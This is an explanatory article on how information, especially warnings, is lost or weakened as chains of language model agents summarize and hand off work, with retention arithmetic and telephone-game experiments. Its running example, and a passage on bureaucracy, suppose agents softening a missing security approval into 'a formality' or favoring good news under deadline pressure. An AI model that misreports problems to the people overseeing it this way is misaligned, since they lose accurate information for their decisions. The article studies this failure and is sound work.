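# Information loss in chains of language model agents

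## Chains of agents and what can be lost between them

A language model agent is a language model given a task, instructions and usually some tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, which it uses over many steps until it finishes. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Developers often divide a large job among several agents. Each one then knows the earlier work mostly through what the previous agent wrote about it, so a problem that one agent noticed may never reach the agent or person who needed to know. Researchers study what information is lost in these chains, what is passed on in a weaker form, and how quickly the chance that a problem reaches the last reader falls as more agents are added in between.

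### Who writes to whom

In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the work among several subagents and collects their results. Each agent has its own context window, the text a model can take in at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

In Anthropic's software for building agents, a subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation and receives only the prompt the parent writes for it. The parent gets back only the subagent's final message, not a full record of what it read or tried, and may summarize that message again in its own reply. Subagents can start their own subagents, and a separate tool handles runs of dozens to hundreds of agents. Several agents may therefore rewrite a deeply nested subagent's finding before a person sees it. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, likewise recommends that subagents return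 summaries instead of raw output.

A handoff is the text that one agent writes for the next in place of its own fuller context. A hop is one agent reading a message and rewriting it. A handoff can be much shorter than the context it replaces. According to Anthropic, a subagent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and send back a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

A single agent can also hand off work to itself. When its working history nears the limit of the context window, the software has the model summarize that history and then restarts it from the summary. Developers call this compaction. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the model keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, discards redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. It is then much like a new employee working from a predecessor's notes, so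 compaction also counts as a hop.

Some systems work differently, and the vocabulary can mislead. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, a "handoff" means that a new agent takes over the conversation and sees all of it, unless the developer filters it. Anthropic's software also allows a "fork", a subagent that begins with a copy of the conversation so far. (A fork still reports back with a single final message.)

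As a model reads, it builds up large arrays of numbers, including the key-value cache, and computes each next word from them. An agent that receives a text message gets none of the sender's numbers and has to start again from the words, as *KVMARK* (2026), a paper on securing channels that do without text, explains. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) count this as a loss of both information and time. Researchers are building ways to transfer the internal state directly, but the models have to be compatible. Transferring the whole cache relies on agents that share one model architecture, and *Beyond tokens* (2026) lists much the same limitation for hidden states, the intermediate values inside a model. Rossi and colleagues get around it by training a small adapter that translates between models, though they call their experiments early. Text needs no adapter, and people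 can read it, which matters a good deal if the last reader is a person.

### A missing approval

Suppose a company wants to send a redacted summary of its security controls to an outside party before a deadline. Company policy requires security approval before sharing such material externally. A reviewing agent finds no approval in the file and reports this to a planner, an agent that draws up the remaining steps. The planner writes to an orchestrator, which writes to the human who decides whether to send the summary. Two hops, the planner and the orchestrator, lie between the reviewer's report and the human.

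This case adapts one from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments on such handoffs. In the paper's version, the last reader is another agent, which acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document anyway.

The reviewer's finding is a concern, meaning a warning, objection, doubt or unmet condition that should affect what happens next. It can fail to have that effect in five ways. The wording in the table is invented.

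| What became of the concern | What the human reads |
|---|---|
| Never written down | "The redacted summary is ready to send." |
| Dropped on the way | "The redacted summary is ready to send." |
| Softened | "The summary is ready. There may be a question about security sign-off." |
| Still mentioned, but no longer stops anything | "Ready to send. Security approval is missing, but that is a formality and will follow." |
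| Arrives and is ignored | "Do not send. Security approval is missing. Request it from the security team." |

The top two rows are identical, so a human investigating afterwards cannot tell whether the reviewer kept quiet or the planner cut a line.

The reviewer may have seen the gap in a tool result, or worked it out in its reasoning, and left it out of its final message. LangChain's *Subagents*, a documentation page for a library used to build agents, calls this a common failure and advises developers to remind the subagent that its supervisor sees only the final output. A researcher needs the reviewer's complete log to catch the omission. Comparing successive messages won't reveal it, because none of them contains the concern.

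A dropped concern is easier to find, because a researcher can list the items in a message before a hop and check which are still there afterwards. Repeating this over many runs lets the researcher estimate per-hop retention, the probability that an item present before the hop is still present after it. Any estimate for a longer chain has to start from some version of that probability.

The same checklist fails when a concern has been softened. "There may be a question about security sign-off" still mentions the approval, so a checker that looks for the topic marks the concern as preserved. To detect the change, a person or another model has to judge how firmly each version states the problem.

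Softening differs from the fourth row, where the sentence is still definite that approval is missing but omits the consequence. Sun and colleagues distinguish whether information is still available to the next agent from whether it still restricts what that agent may do. They check the handoff for four things: that the work must stop, which condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. They use "deactivation" for cases where a stop requirement is lost or weakened into a remark that the next agent may set aside. Because the term covers both, a deactivation rate mixes several rows of the table and is not directly comparable with a count of missing facts.

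Comparing texts will not reveal a fault in the last row, because the message is intact. The researcher has to observe what the reader does, ideally by giving similar readers the same message with and without the warning. The final action alone is a poor guide to the quality of the handoff. A human may send the document despite a perfect message, or may hold it back after a bad one because they checked the approval independently.

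The same chain can therefore do well on one measure and badly on another. If every planner keeps the words "security approval" but calls it a formality, a checklist of topics will show no loss, even though the document still goes out.

### Most of what disappears ought to

A summary is meant to leave things out, so not every missing detail is damage. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer support agent that has to diagnose a technical fault and also look up the customer's order. If the agent does the lookup itself, it adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history to its context, nearly all of them useless for the diagnosis. If a subagent does the lookup, the main agent gets only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. The subagent leaves out at least 95% of the text, and the system works better as a result. One reason is that models recall any particular part of their context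 less accurately as the context grows, which engineers call context rot.

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a single incident that illustrates why agents don't simply forward everything to one another. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, had four subagents working on one codebase when the orchestrator suggested checking on them. The checking tool fetched a background agent's full raw transcript, which ran to tens of thousands of tokens, and did so again on a second check. All of that text stayed in the orchestrator's context for every later turn. Garg had no detailed record of token use and doesn't claim to know whether this used the most tokens in the session.

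The writer of a handoff has to decide what is irrelevant before anyone knows what will matter. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose subtle details "whose importance only becomes apparent later". A note that an approval is missing could be lost this way. To a planner whose task is to meet a deadline, it is one short line among many about formatting, recipients and dates, even though it should stop the work. A fair test of a handoff therefore needs a list, fixed in advance, of what the next reader has to know. Without that list, the share of the original text that survives is close to meaningless.

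### The game of telephone

Builders of these systems have known about the problem for some time. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes the research feature in Claude. A lead agent plans the research and starts subagents that search in parallel. Each subagent condenses its findings for the lead agent, and another agent adds the citations at the end. Anthropic had good reason to accept some loss of information, because on its internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%.

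The account compares relaying results through the lead agent to a "game of telephone", in which a whispered message gets distorted as it passes from player to player. Anthropic's remedy is to have subagents save their work in files or other external storage and pass back only a short reference, so that whoever needs the result can open the original. Anthropic recommends this especially for structured output such as code, reports and charts, and says it also reduces the overhead of copying long results through the conversation. The account gives no figures for how much information was being lost or how much the change helped.

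In the approval case, the reviewer would save its report, and the planner and orchestrator would pass on the file's location. This preserves the reviewer's wording, but it doesn't help with a concern the reviewer never wrote down. It also only works if somebody opens the file, and a human with a deadline and a positive covering note may not. A reference to a one-line warning is hardly shorter than the warning, so it would be simpler to copy the line unchanged. That doesn't happen by default either, and according to Anthropic, developers who want a subagent's exact words to reach the user have to add an instruction.

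Information can also be lost when a lead agent delegates work to subagents. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave brief instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

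Anthropic's later guide also questions how teams divide work among agents. Teams that split a job by role, with separate agents to plan, implement, test and review, got a "telephone game" in which each handoff degraded the message. In one such experiment, the subagents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The guide recommends splitting by context instead, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. It makes an exception for agents that only verify, because they need to know little about how the work was done. That is sensible for a verifier's input, but the missing approval is a verifier's output, which still has to be passed on.

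The comparison with telephone also points to a research method, the transmission chain, in which each participant sees only the previous participant's output and passes on a new version. It comes from the study of human memory and rumor. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, credit a line of work that includes Frederic Bartlett (1932) and Gordon Allport and Leo Postman (1947) with showing that retelling makes content simpler and more uniform. In their own version a language model takes the place of each person. Every agent in the chain starts fresh, with the previous agent's text and an instruction that never changes, so the text is the only memory the chain has. They write a single step as

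$$s_{t+1} \sim \mathbb{T}(s_t \mid \mathcal{C})$$

where $s_t$ is the text after $t$ steps, $\mathcal{C}$ is the fixed instruction, and $\mathbb{T}$ is the model, which draws its next version at random from the many it might write. Because the instruction stays the same, Ghafouri and Ferrara can put any steady change in the text down to the retelling itself. The price is some distance from a working system, where the planner and the orchestrator have different jobs, and where one of them may have a deadline to meet.

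## The arithmetic of survival over many relays

Suppose the planner in the missing-approval case keeps the reviewer's warning in 90% of runs, and the orchestrator keeps it in 80% of the runs where the planner's message still contains it. The warning then reaches the human 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. These are made-up rates, but the calculation works for any chain. With $n$ hops,

$$S(n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

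where $p_i$ is the per-hop retention at hop $i$. Plotted against $n$, $S(n)$ is the survival curve, the share of the original items still present after each hop. The formula is exact as long as each $p_i$ counts only the runs in which the item got that far, and an item that drops out never comes back. The product can't exceed its smallest factor. If one planner keeps only 30% of warnings, careful agents further along can't lift the total above 30%.

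When every hop has the same retention $p$, the formula becomes $S(n) = p^n$. Setting that equal to one half and solving for the number of hops gives the half-life:

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p}$$

| Retention per hop | After 1 hop | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Half-life in hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 69 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 |
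| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | 1 |

If five agents in a row each keep 90% of what they should, only 59% reaches the end. A developer who wants 90% of warnings to survive five hops needs about 97.9% retention at each one. Differences between high retention rates are hard to measure. Agents with 98% and 99% retention would deliver 82% and 90% of items over ten hops, but in a one-hop test on 100 items they would typically differ by a single item.

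The reviewer also has to write the warning down, and the last reader has to act on it. If each happens 90% of the time, the 72% falls to 58%. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) makes a similar division between whether an agent picks the relevant evidence to send, whether the message format can carry what the reader needs, and whether the reader uses it. In one test, a Qwen model received a table of 1,024 entries in a compact code and had to use a single entry. It answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, although nothing was missing from the message. With a larger allowance for reasoning, it got all 25.

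### Why one average rate misleads

The items in a message don't all have the same chance. Suppose half the items in a report are sturdy, with a retention of 0.99 (the recipient's name, the deadline), and half are fragile, with a retention of 0.5 (qualifications and minor-looking caveats). A one-hop test finds that 74.5% of items survive. A researcher who takes 0.745 as a constant rate will predict 23% after five hops. The correct figure is

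$$\frac{0.5^5 + 0.99^5}{2} \approx 49\%$$

| Hops | All items, actual | All items, predicted from a constant 0.745 | Fragile items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 74.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 41.3% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 22.9% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 45.3% | 5.3% | 0.1% |

The fragile items disappear in the first few hops and the sturdy ones remain, so the curve falls steeply and then flattens, even though all the agents are equally reliable. Among the items still present, average retention climbs from 74.5% at the first hop to 96% at the fifth. Any mixture behaves this way to some degree, because the average of $p^n$ is never smaller than the $n$th power of the average $p$. Experimenters have measured such two-phase curves in chains of language models.

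A one-hop average therefore understates how well the typical item survives a long chain and greatly overstates how well a fragile concern does. If the missing approval is one of the fragile items, its chance of surviving five hops is 3%, far below both the 49% and the 23%.

A flat tail can also arise because the hops differ, even if the items are much alike. For example, the first planner may have condensed twenty pages into one, and the later agents passed along a page that needed no shortening. A researcher can tell the two causes apart by adding new items at the third hop. Many of them will be lost if some items are fragile by nature, but most will survive if only the first hop dropped many items.

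### When agents invent concerns

Agents add things as well as dropping them. A planner might write "pending security approval" in a message because messages of that kind usually contain the phrase. Let $a$ be the probability that a hop drops a real flag, and $b$ the probability that it puts a flag into a message that had none. If $f_n$ is the chance that the message carries a flag after $n$ hops, then

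$$f_{n+1} = (1-a)\,f_n + b\,(1-f_n) = b + (1-a-b)\,f_n$$

Now run this twice, starting from $f_0 = 1$ when there is a real concern and from $f_0 = 0$ when there is none. The lone $b$ cancels when one subtracts the two results, and the gap between them after $n$ hops is

$$(1-a-b)^n$$

If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.05$, then after five hops the human sees a flag in 63% of the cases with a real concern and in 19% of the cases without one. This chain would look better than one that invents nothing, where the first figure is 59%, if we counted only surviving flags. The extra four points come from flags that one agent dropped and a later agent made up again. As the chain grows, both chances approach $b/(a+b)$, here one in three, and at that limit a flag carries no information about whether there was a real concern.

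The damage is worse when real concerns are rare. If one file in ten lacks its approval, a flag is correct 67% of the time after one hop and 27% of the time after five. A human would be fairly sensible to learn to ignore such flags. Retention alone is also easy to game, since an agent can score 100% by flagging every message, which doesn't help the reader find the real concerns.

Real agents make both kinds of mistake. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) had small models condense documents for a larger model that answered questions about them. Of the faulty condensed versions, 33.3% contained no answer, 30.4% left out necessary details, and 36.3% contained a wrong answer. A wrong answer isn't exactly a false alarm, but these results show that missing content is only part of the problem. A test of a relay needs some messages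 with no concern in them, so that the researcher can estimate $b$ as well as $a$.

### The same problem in human offices

The economist Oliver Williamson applied this arithmetic to firms in "Hierarchical control and optimum firm size" (1967). He assumed that each level of a firm carries out only a fraction $\alpha$ of what the level above intends. With $n$ levels there are $n-1$ handoffs, so a fraction $\alpha^{n-1}$ of the intention reaches the bottom. This is the equal-retention formula with different symbols. Williamson wanted to explain why firms don't grow forever. If each manager has five subordinates and $\alpha$ is 0.9, adding a level multiplies the workforce by 5 but the useful work by only 4.5. This shortfall compounds with each added level, and the firm also has to pay more managers.

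Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, rebuilt this model so that the quality of communication between levels can change over time. They conjecture from their simulations that every hierarchy eventually becomes permanently uncontrollable, even in a completely stable environment.

Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, gave no formula but said more about which information gets distorted. Officials distort what they pass up and down, and under many common conditions these distortions become "cumulative rather than self-correcting" as the number of levels rises. Those at the top get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Random forgetting wouldn't produce this bias, but Downs's officials act partly out of self-interest, and many want promotion. According to Econlib's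 discussion of the economist Gordon Tullock, supervisors fall back on criteria such as flattery, seniority and popularity where no market measures performance. In terms of retention, bad news has a lower $p$ than good news at every level, so the information most likely to be lost is what the top needs. Language model agents have no careers to protect, but a planner instructed to meet a deadline could plausibly favor good news too.

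Officials also condense because they have limited attention. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites *Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1967) for the rule that the longer the messages are, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. An orchestrator with a fixed context window faces the same trade-off between the number of subagents and the length of their reports.

One objection to the whole approach is that $\alpha$ need not be a fixed property of a hierarchy. Calvo and a co-author showed that loss of control may limit the size of a firm if employees know when someone is monitoring them, but that the height of the hierarchy sets no limit if they can't tell. Their argument depends on employees responding to incentives, so it applies only loosely to software, but retention still depends on how people run the chain as well as on its length. Downs advised keeping redundant channels and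 ways of bypassing the middle levels. These let the people at the top check how much the official channel distorts, even though they look wasteful.

### Several routes to the same reader

Redundancy has its own formula. If a concern travels by $m$ independent routes of $k$ hops each, the chance that at least one copy arrives is

$$1 - (1 - p^k)^m$$

With a retention of 0.8 per hop, one five-hop route delivers the concern 33% of the time, and three such routes deliver it 70% of the time. A single two-hop route delivers it 64% of the time. Removing three agents from the chain is therefore nearly as effective as adding two more chains, and it uses far fewer agents.

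The formula also depends heavily on the routes being independent. In the earlier example of a report with half fragile and half sturdy items, one five-hop route delivers 49% of all items. Three routes would deliver 87% if they failed independently, but an item that is fragile on one route is fragile on the others too. Three routes raise the share of fragile items delivered only from 3% to 9%, and nearly all the sturdy items already arrive by one route, so the overall figure is about 55%.

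Routes that run on the same model are likely to be in this position, since a line that looks unimportant to one copy will probably look unimportant to the next. Shin (2026) writes in *The Reasoning Trap* that debating copies of one model produce "diverse phrasings of the same perspective". The same worry applies to relays, even though they aren't debates. A different model, or a person who opens the reviewer's original report, should add more than a third copy of the planner would.

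Adding routes also adds false alarms. With $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.05$ and three independent five-hop routes, at least one flag arrives in 95% of cases with a real concern and 46% of cases without one. The gap between these two rates is 49 points, only slightly more than the 44 points for a single route.

### What the data processing inequality proves

The shrinking gap is one case of a general theorem in information theory. The mutual information between two things, written $I(Y;X)$, is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Let $Y$ be the fact the last reader needs (whether the approval is missing), $C$ the writer's full context, and $M$ a message written from $C$ alone. The data processing inequality is

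$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

In words, rewriting a text can't add information about $Y$ that the text didn't already contain. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a proof in terms of errors that is easy to follow. Suppose some reader makes good decisions from $M$. Anyone who holds $C$ could write the same message, with the same random choices along the way, and then decide exactly as that reader would. The best possible decision from $C$ is therefore at least as good as the best possible decision from $M$. Applying this at every hop gives

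$$I(Y;M_0) \geq I(Y;M_1) \geq \cdots \geq I(Y;M_n)$$

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, work out how much the best possible reader loses in total. They score a reader's probabilities by logarithmic loss, which punishes confident mistakes severely. The extra loss at the end of the chain is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(Y; M_{i-1} \mid M_i)$$

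Each term is the information about $Y$ that one message contains and the next lacks. No term is negative, so the losses add up, and later rewriting cannot recover the lost information.

A hop can lose all the relevant information even when no agent makes a mistake. Chu and Shen describe one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived, with two equally likely types. If each agent reports only its probability that the two match, each correctly reports 50%, and the reader learns nothing. If they exchange the connector types instead, they can tell whether the two match. In a fuller version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and forwarding the underlying facts gave it in all 60. In a separate task with nine settings, the theoretical loss matched the penalty they measured in their larger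 model to within 0.020 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). These results are a good reason to send the evidence along with the verdict, since "No approval on file as of this morning" gives the next agent more information than "moderate compliance risk".

The inequality does not specify how much information is lost at each relay. A chain of a thousand agents that each copy their message word for word loses nothing. When information is lost, the amount depends on the model writing the message. He et al. estimated the mutual information between documents and their summaries, and found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Answers based on the larger model's summaries were also 1.6 times as accurate.

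The theorem also describes what the best possible reader could do, and language models fall short of that. Because of context rot, a model may do better with a short message than with the long context it came from. Tran and Kiela allow for this by distinguishing the full context from the degraded version that a model effectively uses. The inequality guarantees that a message holds no more information than the full context, but the message may still hold more than the degraded version.

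The bound on $M$ applies only to an agent that has nothing except $M$. If an orchestrator opens the reviewer's saved report, the planner's omissions no longer limit what it can know. Ao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for checking: a new outside signal, such as the result of running a test, can improve the best possible decision, but rereading a message can't. In their experiment on questions about fictional entities, a model scored 24.3% without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one.

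Shin's debates fit this pattern. In one setup, the agents kept 88% of the baseline accuracy, but a score for how well the evidence supported their reasoning fell by 43%. Checking only the final answers would have missed most of the loss. A procedure that went back to the evidence in each round recovered 98% of the baseline score.

### How much accuracy real chains lose

Tran and Kiela also measured how much is lost when agents pass messages. They gave single agents and several multi-agent designs the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers, and asked questions that require linking several facts. In the design closest to a relay, a planner splits the question into steps, a series of agents works through them in order, and a final agent assembles the answer.

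With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent scored an average of 41.8% across four models and two sets of questions, and the relay scored 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were 42.6% and 38.7%. The relay's loss of about four points is real but far from a collapse. This gap matters more than the absolute scores because the models date from 2025 or earlier (Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1). At the larger budget, designs in which agents debated or took parallel roles came within one point of the single agent.

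The relay beat the single agent in some conditions. It won clearly when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, as their argument about degraded context predicts. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but did not reverse it.

Their logs also show where some of the loss occurred. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent got 124 questions right that the relay got wrong. In 23 of these, the correct answer appeared in the relay's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same error on 9 of the 72 questions that only the relay got right, so even one agent can lose a finding between its reasoning and its final answer.

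Ao and colleagues report a much larger drop. On 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.7% alone and 22.5% in a relay of five agents. The full series of scores doesn't support the conclusion that information decays at every hop. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The last column rescales the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

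| Agents in the relay | Accuracy | Accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 41.2% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 43.5% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 22.5% | −0.03 |

Three quarters of the advantage over guessing disappears at the first handoff, and the next agent causes no further loss. A constant retention rate would not produce those numbers.

The instructions explain most of it. Ao and colleagues told the first agent to analyze the question in two or three paragraphs, to say which fields of knowledge were relevant, and not to answer it. The later agents never saw the question or the four options. Unless the analysis happened to repeat the options, the last agent had to choose between letters without knowing what they stood for. The design had removed the content before any agent had a chance to lose it. (The five-agent score is even slightly below guessing, which lost information alone wouldn't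 explain. Unusable answers or a preference for one letter might.)

Another comparison in the same paper has a similar problem. A three-agent relay that passed along a probability for each of the four options scored 75.2%, against 58.1% for a prose relay on the same 50 questions. Ao and colleagues attribute the gap to the message format, but the relays also differed in whether agents could pass on an answer. Writing down four probabilities in effect answers the question, which agents in the prose relay were forbidden to do.

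The experiment shows that a chain can fail almost completely when the first message leaves out what the last reader needs, but it can't provide a value of $p$ for agents that are trying to pass information on.

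## Telephone-game experiments with language models

In a telephone-game experiment, language models form a transmission chain, in which each agent rewrites a text and passes it to the next. The first agent receives a complete text, usually written by a person. Every agent gets the same instruction, such as "rephrase this without changing the meaning", and the chain runs for five to 500 hops. The researcher scores the text after each hop and runs many chains because the rewriting is partly random. The results depend heavily on the instruction and on what the score measures.

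### Texts that drift toward the same place

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, started from 20 human-written texts and ran chains of 50 hops with six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. Depending on the chain, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. They ran each combination of text, model and task five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

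They scored every version on toxicity (how rude or disrespectful a classifier judges it to be), positivity, length in characters, and difficulty, an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs. They were looking for attractors, values that a property moves toward wherever it starts. To find them, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property after 50 hops from its initial value:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0$$

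If $s$ lies between −1 and 1, repeating the 50 hops again and again brings the property ever closer to $I/(1-s)$, the attractor's position. Its strength is $1-s$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $I$ is 300 characters and $s$ is 0.4. The attractor is then at 500 characters and has a strength of 0.6. A text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 after 50 hops, 580 after 100 and 532 after 150, while a text of 100 characters grows toward the same length. At a strength of 1, the final value doesn't depend on the starting text at all. (Flags that agents drop and invent follow the same kind of rule, with an attractor at $b/(a+b)$.)

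Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. That criterion is fairly easy to meet, so the attractors' strengths are more informative. Attractors were strongest under "continue", weaker under "take inspiration" and weakest under "rephrase". Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties and fell quickly to almost zero, whereas the spread of positivity changed little under "rephrase". GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer.

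Results after the first hop were often a poor predictor of results later in the chain. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one hop but much more toxic after nine.

A planner passing on a reviewer's report is closest to the "rephrase" condition, where the pull was weakest. But none of the four scores measures whether the content is still accurate. A rewritten report could keep its tone, length and reading level but falsely state that security had approved the document.

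### Facts lost in translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured how factual accuracy changes under repeated translation. They had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times, with each round trip counting as two hops. They used 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections (books, film scripts and BBC news). The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with Gemma 2 9B added in some chains. After each round trip, the researchers split the English version into single claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check each one against the original. The factuality score is the share of claims that the original supports.

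The damage depended heavily on the language. It was smallest with French, German and Dutch and largest with Thai. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the models had seen less Thai in training. On the news articles, the average slope of Llama's factuality score was −0.004 for French and −0.018 for Thai, and Mistral's slopes were −0.007 and −0.038. These slopes can be used to rank the chains, but they can't be a constant loss per round, because a loss of 0.018 per round would exceed the whole scale within 100 rounds.

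In one Thai chain, the original story was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the car was only damaged. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a rock came loose from it. By round 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion. By round 100, the money had gone to a small car. The number 50,000 was still in the story at the end, but with the wrong currency, vehicle and event.

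Mohamed and colleagues also ran more complicated chains, which picked a model at random for each translation:

| Languages between English and English | Models | Hops per round | Factuality after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, Thai | Llama, Mistral | 3 | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai | Llama, Mistral, Gemma | 3 | 0.075 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai, Chinese, German | Llama, Mistral | 5 | 0.054 | 0.04 |

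Nearly all the information loss happened in the first ten rounds, after which little of the original information remained. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that extra languages speed up distortion. However, ten rounds involve 50 rewrites with four languages but only 30 with two, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more rewrites.

The number of models doesn't explain much either. Adding Gemma slowed the loss here, but in a rephrasing test on 30 news articles, the same three models together lost facts fastest. The quality of the individual models seems to matter more. When Llama and Mistral shared a chain between English and Thai, the slope was −0.035, far closer to the −0.038 for Mistral alone than to the −0.018 for Llama alone. That fits the idea that a fact survives only if every agent passes it on, so accurate agents can't make up for what a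 less accurate one drops.

Temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable next word, also had a clear effect. When Llama repeatedly translated 30 articles to French and back, factuality kept falling at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero, it dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, even though Mohamed and colleagues call distortion unavoidable.

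The factuality score checks only the claims that are still in the text, so it misses omissions. A version that doesn't mention that security approval is missing but gets everything else right would score 100%. Mohamed and colleagues also used measures of word overlap, which fall when text is omitted, but only in proportion to the length of the omitted text. If a 200-word report loses the sentence "Security approval is still missing", 195 of its words remain, an overlap of 97.5%.

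### When rewriting settles and when it keeps changing

Near a temperature of zero, a model almost always picks the most probable next word, so the same input gives nearly the same output every time. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable word, a chain that returns to an earlier sentence must repeat the same loop forever. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, using opening sentences from the same three collections. Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, kept changing "begin" to "start" and back in a sentence about a prologue.

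With ordinary random sampling, most chains didn't settle. GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 distinct sentences per chain in the first 50 hops, depending on the collection, and 104 to 163 over 500 hops. In the last 50 of those 500 hops, 66% to 76% of chains still produced at least one new sentence, and only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three or fewer distinct sentences. Alternating between two instructions or two models increased the variety, although some sentences still came back. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly, but individual sentences inside them often did.

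Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, seem to report the opposite. Over 15 rounds of paraphrasing with eight models, each version closely resembled the one from two steps earlier. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched models or instructions at random, and when they raised the temperature as far as they could without producing nonsense.

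These results conflict less than they appear to, since both are consistent with a chain that keeps changing its wording within a small group of similar sentences. Geng and colleagues count a repeat only if two sentences match exactly, while Wang and colleagues count the edits between them, so a near-repeat counts as similar. Wang and colleagues also generated ten candidates at each step and kept the most probable, which removes much of the randomness.

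A chain can settle on stable wording after a warning has already been lost, and it will then reproduce that version perfectly. However, Wang and colleagues found that models with stronger cycles tended to keep more of the meaning. They also observed that, after the first paraphrase, models mostly swap words and phrases for synonyms. If that holds for reports too, the first agent to rewrite a concern is the most likely to lose part of it.

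### What the relays are told about accuracy

Mohamed and colleagues compared three translation prompts: a bare request to translate, a standard prompt with an instruction to preserve all the meaning, and a stricter one that also prohibited adding, omitting or modifying any detail. Translations preserved more of the original when the prompt was stricter.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of experiments that use groups of language models to simulate human society, tests the effect of such instructions more directly. It replicates a telephone game from *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which looked for the "rumor chain effect", the distortion of information as it passes from person to person. The agents in the original game were told to pass the message on "as accurately as possible", an instruction that people spreading rumors don't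 usually have.

The replication passed 20 of the original texts through chains of 15 GPT-3.5 agents, with five runs per text. One set of 100 chains kept the accuracy instruction. Agents in a second set were told only to relay the message, and those in a third were told to be as inaccurate as possible. SimCSE measured similarity of meaning by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.

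Similarity to the original fell significantly faster without the accuracy instruction, so the original prompt had been weakening the rumor effect. The reported coefficient is 0.011, and if that is the extra loss per hop, it adds up to about 0.17 over the chain. The introduction to *The PIMMUR Principles* lists telephone-game decay among the effects that vanish or reverse under neutral instructions, but in this replication the decay got worse.

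The neutral chains did not differ significantly from those told to be inaccurate, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that saying nothing about accuracy is as bad as asking for errors. The p-value was 0.079, close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and the estimated difference (0.044) was larger than the one that reached significance, though much less precise. The replication also relies on a single old model. It does suggest that developers should ask for accuracy explicitly, which takes one line in a prompt.

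### Certainty that creeps upward

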